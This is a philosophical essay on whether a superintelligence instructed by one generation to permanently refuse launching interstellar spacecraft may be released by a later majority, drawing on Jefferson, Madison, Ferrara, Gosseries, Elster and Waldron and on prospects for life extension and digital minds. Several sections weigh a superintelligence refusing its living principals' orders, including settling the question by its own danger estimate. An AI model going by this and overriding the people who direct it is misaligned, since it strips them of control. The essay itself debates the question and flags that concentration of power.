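# Life Extension, Enhancement and Digital Minds: Who May Revoke a Civilisation's Precommitment

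## A civilisation that binds itself, and the question of who may undo it

People make a precommitment when they limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. A saver locks money away until retirement, and a nation adopts a constitution that a bare majority cannot amend. A civilisation that had built a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, could go further by instructing the system to refuse the civilisation's later orders. Whether anyone may later withdraw that instruction depends partly on who is still alive, and on whether they are still the people who gave it.

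Suppose the world's population votes, and a majority decides that a superintelligence must permanently refuse any order to launch self-copying spacecraft to other stars. The voters fear that whoever launches first could hold most of the reachable universe forever, and they do not trust anyone, including themselves, in a race with so much at stake. A hundred years later, the population votes again, and a majority orders the launch.

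Everyone who had the right to vote in the first vote is an original authoriser, including those who opposed the ban or did not vote. Those who demand the launch a century later are the revoking population. With historical lifespans, hardly anyone could belong to both groups, since a voter aged 18 at the first vote would be 118 at the second. The bioethics paper *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025) notes that the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122.

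### Ulysses at the mast

The usual model for such a decision comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the sorceress Circe, he has his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and row on, whatever he begs of them. This lets him hear the song and still get home, which no unbound sailor could do. The political theorist Jon Elster took the episode as a model for constitutions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), though he later qualified the comparison.

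Ulysses's plan works because of four features. Circe told him beforehand what would tempt him and where, so the crew could treat his pleading as a predicted symptom. The crew could not hear the song, so it could not sway the people in charge of the ropes. The binding ended once the ship had passed the island. Finally, the man who begged for release was undoubtedly the same man who had given the order to tie him up.

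In the case of the two votes, the superintelligence corresponds to Ulysses' crew, and whatever stops later voters from persuading it corresponds to the wax in the crew's ears. The comparison is weaker on the other points. Once his ship was out of earshot, Ulysses could show whether he still wanted to go to the Sirens, but a permanent ban never gives the population a similar chance to show that it still wants the launch. The first voters also had no warning as exact as Circe's, and could only guess what a later majority might want and why.

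A demand for release can therefore arise in two ways. It may come from the temptation that the voters who adopted the ban foresaw, if some coalition has worked out how rich the first launcher would become and has persuaded a majority to want a share. If the superintelligence obeys, the ban fails in the very situation the voters adopted it for. But people may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Perhaps a century of work has produced a way of dividing the stars that no party can cheat, which removes the old fear. A refusal would then hold a whole civilisation to a judgement that the original voters would themselves have dropped. The two demands might be worded identically, and sincerity would not distinguish them either, since Ulysses was sincere when he ordered his crew to untie him from the mast.

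*Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short online essay, compares AI to the Sirens' song and continues the story past Homer's ending. In its scenario, the crew unties Ulysses and he at once orders the ship back to the island. If they refuse, he finds a new crew who know nothing of the danger. An order given after the song has ended looks more considered than one given during it, but it could still be a lasting effect of having heard the song. The new crew raises a separate problem, because a captain who cannot persuade the people holding the ropes may be able to replace them. Civilisations have always replaced both the people bound by a commitment and the people enforcing it, without anyone planning it.

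### The dead agreed and the living did not

Generational turnover, the replacement of a population's members through deaths and births, means that a precommitment eventually binds people who did not make it. By the time of the second vote, the original authorisers are dead. The people whom the superintelligence refuses never agreed to be bound, and they can fairly say that, unlike Ulysses, they were tied up by their great-grandparents and not by their own choice. Political philosophers have proposed several reasons why later people might still owe something to such a decision, from tacit consent to the idea of a people that persists through its generations, but each theory has to start from this complaint.

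Generational turnover eventually leaves no one alive who consented to the ban, but it may also bring in people able to see that the ban was a mistake. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that death naturally limits how long any set of values or structure of power lasts. Even deeply entrenched values give way in time, because each generation only partly adopts its parents' outlook. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may depend on the same process.

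In human institutions, the judges and officials who enforce a commitment also retire, and their successors interpret the old text differently. A superintelligence that keeps its original goals has no such successors, so any change of course has to come from the population that gives it orders. The make-up of that population therefore matters more than it does under an ordinary constitution.

The ban is an attempt at lock-in, a large and lasting reduction in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out. MacAskill takes the idea from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and points out that a society can be locked in even if those in power could change course, because they never want to. A ban on launching might last for ten thousand years because a superintelligence refuses every request, or because nobody with a vote ever makes one.

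### Three changes to the population

Radical life extension is medical change that slows or stops ageing, so that people live for centuries or longer. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) recalled a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair dismissed fears about life extension because he thought medicine could achieve only a modest gain, say 30 per cent. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who worried about lives without any fixed limit, replied that modest success often leads to advances far beyond what anyone expected, and de Grey sided with him. The difference matters for the two votes because only the larger kind of extension would keep many of the original authorisers alive to vote on revocation. A gain of 30 per cent would stretch an average life of 80 years to 104, and most people who voted at 18 would still be dead when the second vote came.

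Cognitive enhancement is deliberate change to a living person's memory, reasoning or motivation beyond the normal human range. An enhanced voter is still alive but has a different mind. Forethought's essay considers an extreme form, in which people choose precisely what to believe and what to want. One of MacAskill's examples is a religious zealot who gives himself a certainty that no evidence can shake. Someone who originally authorised the ban could make her loyalty to it equally unshakeable, so that her own mind bound her to it, or she could just as well remove that loyalty.

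A digital mind runs on a computer. Some would be uploads, which copy the structure of a particular human brain, and an upload might claim to remember casting a ballot in the first vote. Others would be designed minds, whose makers chose some of their values. A designed mind could also be biological, if parents or governments learned to choose children's preferences. Digital minds do not age, and anyone with the hardware and the files can make more of them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s, or training a close imitation, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The same method would work on an electorate. The captain who needs a new crew would no longer have to look for ignorant sailors, because he could have sailors made who knew all about the island and sincerely wished to go there.

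These technologies have little in common as engineering, and without a shared cause there would be no reason to expect them in the same century. MacAskill thinks the shared cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work across the board as well as people can. He assumes AGI would speed up research so much that society would pass through many of the relevant inventions within years or decades. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the longer essay, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI capability grows faster and faster, will begin within ten years. If rapid industrial growth follows, he expects many of the changes to arrive "in quick succession", though he says he is not very confident about any of this.

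If he is right, the timing is awkward for anyone who plans a ban. If a population instructs a superintelligence soon after building it, the instruction will come shortly before changes to the population's lifespan, minds and membership. The system that enforces the instruction would probably also do much of the research behind those changes.

### Where the three stand in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet slow human ageing as much as the case requires, and demographic data give little sign that this will happen soon. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and three colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* arguing that radical life extension is implausible this century. They used the phrase to mean a continued gain of about three years of life expectancy per decade, which is far milder than lives of centuries. According to Scientific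 American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States, and found that improvement had slowed almost everywhere. Even in Hong Kong, whose population lives longest, they expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. If the old pace had continued, about one Japanese woman in five would live past 120, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

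Olshansky has held this view for a long time and has bet money on it. The Scientist's *Wanna Bet?* describes the $300 fund that he and the biologist Steven Austad set up to pay out in 2150, when interest and further contributions might have raised it to $500 million. Austad bet that somebody will live to 150, while Olshansky allows that somebody might reach 130.

Other demographers object more to the firmness of the conclusion than to the data. *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2024) reports that two of the institute's researchers, Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, replied in the same journal that further progress will be difficult but that forecasters should not ignore the optimistic scenarios. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i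 Arolas, 2025) used a different method and also found a slowdown. It grouped people by year of birth and forecast how long those born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each new birth year, a pace that would have brought those born in 1980 to an average of 100. The six forecasting methods gave gains of between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and no birth year in the forecasts reaches an average of 100.

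Over half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which rich countries have already reduced so far that little remains to gain. In Switzerland, the detailed case study, people over 60 account for only 5 per cent of it. The forecasts therefore show that preventing early deaths can no longer lengthen lives much in rich countries, but they leave open what a drug that acted on ageing itself might do. Olshansky and his colleagues make the same reservation, calling further radical extension implausible *unless* new technologies address ageing. MacAskill expects a superintelligence to develop such technologies.

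As of 2026, no treatment for ageing has been rigorously tested and approved, according to a *Science* article reposted by the Barshop Institute (2026). The US health research agency ARPA-H is paying seven teams up to $144 million in total, partly for what it describes as the first clinical trials aimed at extending the years people spend in good health. One of these trials, VITAL-H in San Antonio, will give 726 adults in their sixties rapamycin, semaglutide, dapagliflozin or a placebo and follow them for three years, Texas Public Radio reports in *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026). Rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice in a 2009 study, but work on marmosets suggested a smaller benefit. A better-known trial, which would test the diabetes drug metformin against ageing, has yet to start. Its organisers were still looking for donors in August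 2026, according to the project's website, the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*.

VITAL-H will measure mobility, cognition and biological markers because a true study of lifespan would take decades. That delay is also a reason to doubt that life extension will arrive as fast as everything else after AGI. A superintelligence might find markers that predict survival well, and people might take unproven treatments anyway. But nobody can confirm that a drug lets people live to a very old age until someone taking it has done so, and digital minds face no comparable wait.

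The most ambitious work goes beyond slowing ageing and tries to reverse it in particular cells. In June Life Biosciences (2026), a company in Boston, announced that it had treated the first participant in a trial of ER-100, a therapy that switches on three genes to return old cells to a more youthful state. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) explains that a virus carries the genes into the nerve cells that connect eye and brain, and an antibiotic turns them on; if the patient stops taking it, they turn off again. The company aims to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, mainly to test whether the method is safe, since reprogramming might push some cells towards cancer. Its chief scientific officer told Ledford that the company is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation at present. Moving from one nerve to a whole body may be much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written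 by a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that reprogramming or any other leading proposal will let people live as long as they like, in part because the body is so tightly integrated that interfering with ageing is likely to do serious harm elsewhere.

Cognitive enhancement has made even less progress. Forethought's 2025 essay described the available means of changing one's own beliefs and preferences, such as new friends, different media, meditation and drugs, as clumsy and limited. None of these would make a voter as different from her earlier self as the case supposes.

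Designed digital minds could well ask for a vote long before the first upload does. Uploads remain far off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the task into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a real or simulated body. All three have advanced a great deal since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the field in 2008. Models of the worm *C. elegans* now reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known patterns of circuit activity. Yet nobody has simultaneously recorded every signal from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Designed minds need no brain scan. MacAskill expects the great majority of future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people have chosen. Companies already train AI systems to behave in chosen ways, although philosophers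 disagree about whether any present system has a mind.

### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the commitment binds more firmly at the second vote if some of the people who authorised it are still alive. Suppose that half of those who now demand the launch also took part in the vote that forbade it. They cannot complain that the dead have bound them. They foresaw a day when they would want the launch, had a say in whether the superintelligence should refuse them, and can still remember what they feared. This makes them much more like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, than any ordinary generation has been, and it gives the superintelligence a better reason to keep refusing. But people who are still alive to keep a commitment are also there to revoke it, and few would deny Ulysses the right to choose his own course once he was untied and thinking clearly. Survival might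 therefore strengthen both the ban and the claim to lift it.

The rival hypothesis is that the changed population is even less the party that made the commitment than a new generation would be. The first voters could make a fair guess at what would tempt their great-grandchildren, who would have human lifespans and weaknesses, but not at what would tempt a woman of 150 who has rebuilt her memory and motives, a thousand copies of one man, or a mind designed to long for the stars. The argument from Ulysses requires people to forecast their own failings accurately, and here the first voters would be forecasting somebody else's. Even so, the superintelligence would not have to obey. If the people who order the launch are not the ones who banned it, they cannot release themselves from the ban as they could from a private resolution. If somebody manufactured their majority to get the launch ordered,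 that order may be exactly what the first voters wanted the superintelligence to refuse.

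## Deciding what makes the commitment binding on people alive later

People need to settle why the first vote should bind anyone a hundred years later before they count how many of the voters are still alive, because the answer determines what is worth counting. The ban might bind because particular people consented to it, in which case it matters a great deal whether they survive. It might bind because a people adopted it as a body, and a people can outlast its members, as a football club outlasts its players. Or it might bind because a launch would be disastrous, in which case it doesn't matter who voted for the ban or whether anyone did.

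These three grounds (consent, authorship and worth) come from a long debate about constitutions. Nearly everyone in that debate assumed that each generation dies and the next replaces it, so each ground needs to be reconsidered once that assumption no longer holds.

### Consent and the claims of the living

Consent can explain why Ulysses's commitment was binding, because he bound only himself. The classic argument against extending consent to later generations dates from September 1789, when Thomas Jefferson was American minister in Paris and the French were drafting a constitution. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from a premise he considered self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and take its produce without owning it.

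Jefferson then argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies and goes back to the society he lived in. If his son receives the land with the father's debts attached, the son owes them because the society's law requires it, not because the father had any natural power over the soil. If the father had such a power, he could have spent the land's income for several generations ahead, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. A society may make rules of this kind for its members because it has authority over them. Nothing has such authority over two successive generations, so Jefferson concluded that they relate to each other as independent nations do.

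Jefferson tested the idea by imagining that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from the bankers of Genoa that the interest equalled France's entire rental income. He argued that the French of 1789 would not have to hand over their country, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors. He applied the same reasoning to constitutions and laws, which he thought lapsed with the people who made them, after 19 years. Enforcing them for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right", and so would a superintelligence's refusal of the second vote.

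Yet Jefferson accepted that a generation could bind itself. He thought that people of 21 with 34 years to live could commit themselves for 34 years, and people of 54 for only one. Because only death sets the limit, his principle would permit perpetual laws in a population that had stopped dying, even though he wrote the letter to rule them out. It would also be much harder on the young. Under a 19-year term, someone who comes of age just after a vote has to live with the result for less than two decades, but if the voters live for a thousand years, she may have to live with it for most of her life.

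James Madison, a leading framer of the American constitution, replied in February 1790 in the letter printed as *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted that it would work in practice. One objection was that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only its natural state, and the dead have since improved it. Madison argued that people who enjoy those improvements owe something in return, which they can give only by carrying out the wishes of those who made them. His example was the debt from the American war of independence, which the borrowers had incurred chiefly for the benefit of posterity. But he thought the living should not owe the dead more than the dead had advanced to them.

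The ban on launching could count as an improvement in Madison's sense. Without it, somebody might have launched within a decade of the first vote, leaving the second voters no unclaimed stars to argue about. They received that benefit on a condition. But his limit applies here too, because the debt of giving up the stars for ever may exceed even the large advance of a century of safety.

Madison's other main objection was that no society can do without tacit assent, meaning agreement inferred from the absence of protest. If silence never counted as assent, everyone who came of age would have to approve each existing law, or at least majority rule. Tacit assent gives the ban some standing during the years when nobody objects to it, but none at the second vote, when a majority openly objects. Even the earlier silence is poor evidence of assent, since people seldom ask for something they know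 a superintelligence will refuse.

Madison's question about majorities is harder for the second voters to answer. He found nothing in the law of nature that entitles 51 people to command 49. He thought the entitlement came from an agreement people had adopted for convenience, and he noted that they could have required a larger share. The second voters want the launch because most of them voted for it. If they rely on majority rule, which they inherited, they cannot also claim that nothing they inherited binds them.

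He also warned that a government that came up for renewal at fixed intervals would be unstable. It would lose the respect that age gives to institutions and would breed factions, and property would fall in value as each deadline approached. A launch ban with a known expiry date might be worse, because rival coalitions would spend the final years building spacecraft. This is a serious reason to leave the ban in place, but it rests on the consequences of expiry and would be just as strong if nobody had ever agreed to the ban.

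Life extension would change the position of only some voters. A surviving first voter can't make Jefferson's complaint that an earlier generation has bound her, and nobody has to infer her agreement from her silence. If she voted against the ban, she at least took part in a procedure that bound both sides. Her neighbour, born thirty years later, can still object that he never had a vote. Consent would therefore bind her but not him, even though a launch cannot happen for him alone.

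### A people that outlives its members

The political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara reopened the debate in his 2023 book *Sovereignty Across Generations*. He calls Jefferson's view, that each living generation holds full authority over its constitution, serial sovereignty. On this view the generations are like successive owners of a car, none of whom has to drive it as the last one did. Ferrara defends sequential sovereignty, on which the constitution's author is the people across all its generations, past and future included, and the living are only co-authors. Azmanova (2024), in her *Introduction* to a symposium on the book, explains that on this view living voters may express their own views, but within the bounds of a political project they share with the other generations.

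A principle that Ferrara calls vertical reciprocity keeps them within those bounds. The living may amend the constitution only in ways that leave it reasonable for earlier and later generations to live under the result. Pellegrino (2025), in a critical article that shares the book's title, *Sovereignty Across Generations*, points out that in this test past generations have a definite will, which anyone can read in the constitution they left, while future generations have only a presumed wish to be as free as their predecessors.

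Ferrara supports his view by imagining six generations, each of which overturns the previous one's arrangements, for example by replacing a president with a parliamentary government or two legislative chambers with one. The new arrangements need not be worse than the old, but the constitution becomes a record of whatever the living currently want. Ferrara believes that something has gone wrong with the legitimacy of such a country. He also believes that a defender of serial sovereignty cannot say what it is, since every generation has only exercised its own right.

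In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Axel Gosseries (2025) agrees that constant change harms the country, but denies that this makes any single change illegitimate. Constant change is expensive, discourages long-term investment and may leave people unsure what sort of country they belong to. He also describes the opposite case, in which an unwise first generation sets up an inefficient and perhaps unfair system and all its descendants keep it. Nobody would take this as a refutation of sequential sovereignty, because a theory about who has the right to decide does not promise that people will decide well. By the same standard, the six generations do not refute the serial view. Gosseries seems right about this, and the launch case supports him. If a civilisation banned and unbanned launches every thirty years, it would be dangerous to live in because of the launches themselves.

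To explain how somebody can be the author of a decision taken before her birth, Ferrara (2024), in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, compares a people to a football team. The whole team wins the match even if only one player scored, and the credit extends to the players on the bench. In the same way, a people can be the author of a constitution that a few hundred representatives wrote. The second voters could then regard the ban as their own, though none of them voted for it.

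Pellegrino objects that the members of this team are unequal. The founders could create a political identity from nothing, while everyone after them has to continue it. If a later generation attempts something new, its act becomes legitimate only when its successors accept it, so it cannot know at the time whether it is acting within its rights. He calls this the founders' privilege and thinks it incompatible with treating generations as equals.

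Ferrara had already answered a similar objection from another critic, Francesca Pasquali, by arguing that founders do not begin from nothing, because they have to interpret a political tradition older than their constitution. He also denied that inherited rules make later citizens less free. He compared them to the rules of chess, which create the game, rather than to traffic rules, which restrict something people could do anyway. A chess player who may not move a rook diagonally has lost no freedom. Nobody has to play chess, he argued, and a generation that no longer wants the common project can leave it by revolution.

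Neither half of the chess comparison applies to the ban. Spacecraft can fly to other stars whether or not a rule about them exists, so the ban is more like a speed limit than the rule for how a rook moves. Chess players can also walk away from the board, but the superintelligence would take that freedom from the second voters, at least for launches. Ferrara's account of why the living are not oppressed depends on their always being able to revolt, which would no longer be true under a system that reliably enforces a commitment against everyone.

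Pellegrino proposes a different test, under which each generation may start again from scratch if it leaves every other generation the same power. A permanent ban fails this test because it leaves later generations no choice. The launch may also fail. If the first to launch could hold most of the reachable universe permanently, the second voters would be denying their successors the choice they accuse the first voters of denying them. The test favours whichever course keeps the question open longest, which for a time could well be the ban.

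All of these writers assume that reciprocity has to hold between people who never meet. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, another critique of Ferrara, argues that people who do not yet exist cannot be parties to an agreement. People alive now can accept duties towards them but cannot oblige them to do anything in return. Very long lives would partly remove this difficulty, because the first voters could bargain with people born two centuries after them and give up something in exchange for continued support of the ban.

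Slower generational turnover would also make it harder to distinguish Ferrara's definition of "the people" from a more modest one. Favara and Sala (2024) report in *Ferrara's Intergenerational Vision of the Liberal Constitution against Populism* that Anna Elisabetta Galeotti suggests defining "the people" as the generations whose lives overlap at a given time. Ferrara answers that the span from great-grandparent to great-grandchild is too short to sustain a constitutional project. If the founders were still alive, the overlap would reach back to the founding, and the two definitions would cover much the same past.

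The founders' privilege would become much more objectionable if founders lived on, because they would be a class of living people with a standing that younger citizens could never acquire. Founders today die, and whatever special authority they had survives only in the documents they left. *Constituent power in political liberalism* (2024) raises a related worry about immigrants when it questions whether a people defined by its history can bind new citizens who arrive with a different one. People born into a society of permanent founders would be in much the same position as those immigrants, and so would newly made minds.

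Someone must speak for a people most of whose members are dead or unborn. Ferrara gives this job to a constitutional court. In the case of the ban, the superintelligence would do it, but it could not reinterpret the ban as a court can reinterpret a constitution. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that racial segregation was compatible with "equal protection of the laws" and in 1954 that it was not, and Ferrara welcomes this kind of reinterpretation. Ballacci (2025), in *Representing the Future*, accepts much of Ferrara's view but fears that if courts alone speak for the long term, living citizens will lose their attachment to the constitution and turn to populists who promise to abolish it. Citizens would have more reason to lose that attachment if their guardian were a superintelligence they could neither replace nor persuade.

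### Two reasons for siding with the present

Gosseries defends serial sovereignty against the six generations and also gives two positive reasons for it. People usually treat these reasons as one because both favour whoever is speaking now. To separate them, he imagines a constitutional court interpreting an old provision. He asks whether the court should consider itself bound by what the country meant by the provision a century ago, and whether it should consider itself bound by what the court itself said about it last year. He answers no to both, but needs a different argument for each.

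Gosseries favours what he calls the living word of a constitution over what it meant a century ago. He argues that people should have power over a decision roughly in proportion to how much it affects them. If nothing we do now can affect the dead, they should have no share in our decisions, but a constitution gives them one if their intentions bind us. The premise that the dead cannot be affected is disputed, and Gosseries cites the philosopher Andreas Bengtson for the opposite view. Someone who devoted her life to preventing a race for the stars might still have an interest in the outcome after her death. But if the premise holds, past majorities should have no say, however large they were. Gosseries would give more democratic weight to a living minority's reading of the constitution than to the reading of many earlier generations.

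This reasoning does not apply to last year's judgment, because the judges who gave it are alive. Here Gosseries relies on the principle that the latest decision prevails. He compares the court to a patient who rewrites her advance directive, the document that tells doctors how to treat her if she can no longer decide. Only her newest version counts, however recent the earlier ones are, because the same person wrote them all. A court that departs from its own precedent may owe the public an explanation, but owing one does not remove its authority to change its mind.

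With ordinary generational turnover, there is no need to distinguish Gosseries's two reasons for letting the second vote prevail. By the time anyone wants to undo an old commitment, its makers are dead, and for Gosseries the living word is enough to decide the matter. The difference appears when people stop dying. Imagine first that everyone who took part in the first vote is still alive a century later and that nobody has been born since. The launch affects these voters as much as it ever did, so the living word gives no reason to disregard their original decision. But they have since decided something else, and the last word still favours the new decision.

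Suppose that many people born after the ban want the launch, and that the first voters are still alive and have not changed their minds. The newcomers cannot appeal to the living word, because their opponents are alive too. They cannot appeal to the last word either, because they never gave an earlier one, and a person does not revoke somebody else's advance directive by writing her own. But like anyone affected by a decision, they have a claim to be heard and counted alongside everyone else. Whether that is enough to lift the ban depends on how many people are on each side and on the voting rule.

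Whether the ban still binds the first voters themselves depends almost entirely on a condition Gosseries sets for a patient's directives. Her latest directive counts only if she is still mentally capable, properly informed and lucid when she writes it. A precommitment is meant to give an earlier decision priority over a later one, and its makers usually justify it by predicting, as Ulysses did, that they will not meet this condition later. In a population without turnover, the dispute over the ban would therefore be about whether the living voters meet the condition, rather than about the rights of the dead.

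Gosseries says that a constitution can bind its makers to a particular amendment procedure, and that they and their successors may have good reasons to follow it, such as predictability and a peaceful transfer of power. But he does not think that breaking an inherited procedure would make a decision illegitimate. If he is right, a superintelligence that refuses lucid and well-informed survivors cannot claim to act on their authority, because they have withdrawn it. It would have to justify its refusal on a different ground, that the launch is too dangerous to allow.

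### Whether a population can bind itself at all

The first vote has so far been treated as something a population did to itself. But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster retreated from his earlier comparison of constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, arguing that people who write constitutions are mostly trying to bind others, including later generations and political opponents taking part in the drafting.

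The ban could easily be a case of this. Suppose that 60 per cent of the first voters lived in countries with no prospect of building a starship and the other 40 per cent in countries close to having one. If the vote divided along those lines, the majority gave up nothing it could have used and restricted its rivals. To the extent that nobody new arrives, life extension would remove the problem of binding successors who were absent from the vote. It would still not make the ban self-binding, because the outvoted 40 per cent would be alive and would have resented it for a hundred years. The ban would also be enforced in a new way. Nations have always had to enforce their constitutions through judges, officials and soldiers drawn from their own citizens, who may waver. A majority that could hand enforcement to a superintelligence would have far more power over its opponents than any constitutional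 convention had.

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld gives the most ambitious answer to Elster in *Freedom and Time* (2001). He argues that a people governs itself by making its own commitments and living up to them over many years, rather than by following its will at each moment. The people as a whole is a single agent that includes majority and minority, founders and descendants, so the framers' binding of "others" is part of how that agent binds itself. Anyone who accepts that such an agent exists has an answer to Elster, but one that bases the commitment's authority on the people's authorship rather than on consent. An outvoted citizen who denies that she is part of that agent will find the answer unconvincing.

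People's motives vary, and we can investigate them. To the extent that people voted for the ban because they feared what they themselves would do with a starship, they bound themselves, whatever the ban also did to their rivals. The comparison with Ulysses fits a survivor better the more she stood to gain from launching when she voted for the ban.

Jeremy Waldron's objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) would hold even if all the voters had been sincere. Waldron contrasts two cases. In the first, someone gives a friend her car keys before a party, and both know that if she asks for them while drunk, the drink will be the cause. In the second, a woman who has wavered for years over religion settles on a faith and gives a friend the keys to her library of theology, with orders never to return them. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the books. A friend who refuses is taking one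 side in her argument with herself, rather than protecting her judgment from something that clouds it.

Waldron thinks that constitutional commitments about rights usually resemble the library. Citizens disagree about rights in good faith when they adopt the commitment, and they still disagree when some of them want to undo it. Calling one opinion sober and the other a temptation assumes the answer. The launch ban is open to this objection because it was controversial from the start. Some of the first voters thought the fear of a race was exaggerated. If they persuade enough of their contemporaries over the following century, the public may have changed its mind rather than given in to temptation.

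An earlier paper, "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988) by the political theorist Stephen Holmes, offers material for a reply. Holmes argued that some inherited rules enable people to govern themselves, as the rules of grammar enable them to speak. Voters cannot decide anything until they know who may vote, how to count the ballots and whether the losing side will be free to try again. People who disagree about everything else need such rules most, so their disagreement is no reason to reopen the rules at every vote. This extends Madison's remark about majorities by adding that the will of the present majority exists only because earlier people fixed a way of finding it out.

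A ban on spacecraft does not look like a rule of that sort, but it might qualify if the first launcher really could take control of nearly everything, because a launch would then end collective decisions for everybody else. Forbidding it would be like forbidding a parliament to abolish elections. But if there were a cheat-proof way of dividing the stars, a launch would leave the second voters' descendants as free to govern themselves as before, and Holmes's argument would no longer support the ban.

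Rubenfeld can add that a commitment which lapsed whenever opinion changed would not be a commitment, since people don't need one to do what they already want. That is true, and it answers the suggestion that a new majority alone can end the ban. But the friend of the woman with the library could make the same point to her. A people that can commit itself can presumably also adopt a new commitment, and the superintelligence cannot determine from Rubenfeld's general point when a new commitment has replaced the old one.

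### The worth of what the ban protects

Someone who has given up on collective self-binding might argue instead that the superintelligence should refuse the launch simply because launching would be terrible. Michelman (2024), in *Political liberalism, dualist democracy and the call to constituent power*, raises a question that points toward this view. He asks Ferrara why anyone should care how a country's present constitution came about, or on whose authority, if it is fully democratic and morally in order.

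Ferrara's despot is meant to show why. An enlightened ruler imposes a just constitution, then uses AI-assisted techniques and compliant historians to persuade later citizens that their ancestors wrote it. The citizens are content with it and judge their ordinary laws by it. Ferrara says that outside observers would still hesitate to call the country a legitimate constitutional democracy, because the story of its founding is false. Many readers will share that hesitation, but it concerns whether the citizens govern themselves, not whether they should obey each provision of the constitution. If the constitution forbids torture, officials have good reason not to torture anyone, and they would have the same reason if they discovered the fraud.

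Gosseries allows for something similar within the serial view. He thinks past decisions may have whatever authority the quality of their arguments gives them, and that justice may require us to hand on certain institutions. He distinguishes handing them on from controlling how future people use what they inherit, and from expecting those people to think it illegitimate to change it. The first voters might have had a duty to ensure that the stars were still unclaimed in a hundred years, but it would not follow that their vote should decide for ever what happens to the stars.

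If the ban binds people because of its worth, it hardly matters whether those who voted for it are still alive. The ban stands while the danger is as great as ever, even if all the first voters are alive, have thought hard about it and unanimously want to launch. Once the danger has gone, the ban no longer binds anyone, even if every survivor still supports it. Survivors have no special power to keep or end the ban, but they remain useful as witnesses because they can explain what they feared and correct a later generation's guesses about it.

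The drawback of this simplicity is that the first vote no longer binds anyone, because a launch terrible enough to forbid was that terrible before anyone voted. The vote becomes evidence about the danger, and somebody must weigh it against a second vote that points the other way. Waldron's point about disagreement applies here too, since people will differ about the danger just as they differ about rights. If the superintelligence settles the question by its own estimate, it is making the decision itself rather than carrying out the population's. A population might want that for a very small number of catastrophes, but it gives the superintelligence much more power than an instruction to remember what the population decided.

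The grounds can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Suppose a population's first voters are all alive, clear-headed and now in favour of a launch that is still as dangerous as they once believed. Consent favours release, worth favours refusal, and authorship depends on whether later generations could reasonably accept what the living propose. Facts about the survivors are not enough to determine which conclusion is correct.

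| Ground | Fact that matters | What ending turnover would change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of particular persons | Which of the original authorisers are alive, and what they want when lucid and informed | Survivors can no longer complain that the dead bind them, though their later word may still replace their earlier one. Newcomers can still say that they never agreed. |
| Authorship by a lasting people | Whether the same political body still exists, and whether past and future generations could accept the change | The people lasts with or without turnover, but its founders stay on as living members, and any privilege they have becomes permanent. |
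| Worth of what the ban protects | Whether a launch is still as dangerous as the first voters feared | Nothing directly. Survivors can give evidence of the original reasons, without any special authority over the outcome. |

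## Counting how much of the original population is left

If the ban binds people because they consented to it, its force depends on how many of those people are still alive. The natural measure is the survivor share, which is the number of original authorisers still alive divided by the number of people now entitled to decide. This measure was of little use while people had normal lifespans, because it always fell to zero within a century or so. Once people stop ageing, it depends much more on how fast new members arrive than on how long the original ones live.

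### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws was his estimate of how long it takes for most of the adults who made a law to die. He took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a society with that many births every year and the same pattern of deaths. Such a society would always contain 617,703 people, including 348,417 over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. It would take six years longer for half of the whole population to die, but that figure includes children, who do not make laws.

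Jefferson anticipated the objection that a law needs no expiry date as long as the living can repeal it. He thought the power of repeal was a poor substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all keep a majority from repealing a law. A superintelligence ordered to refuse repeal would be a greater obstacle than any of these.

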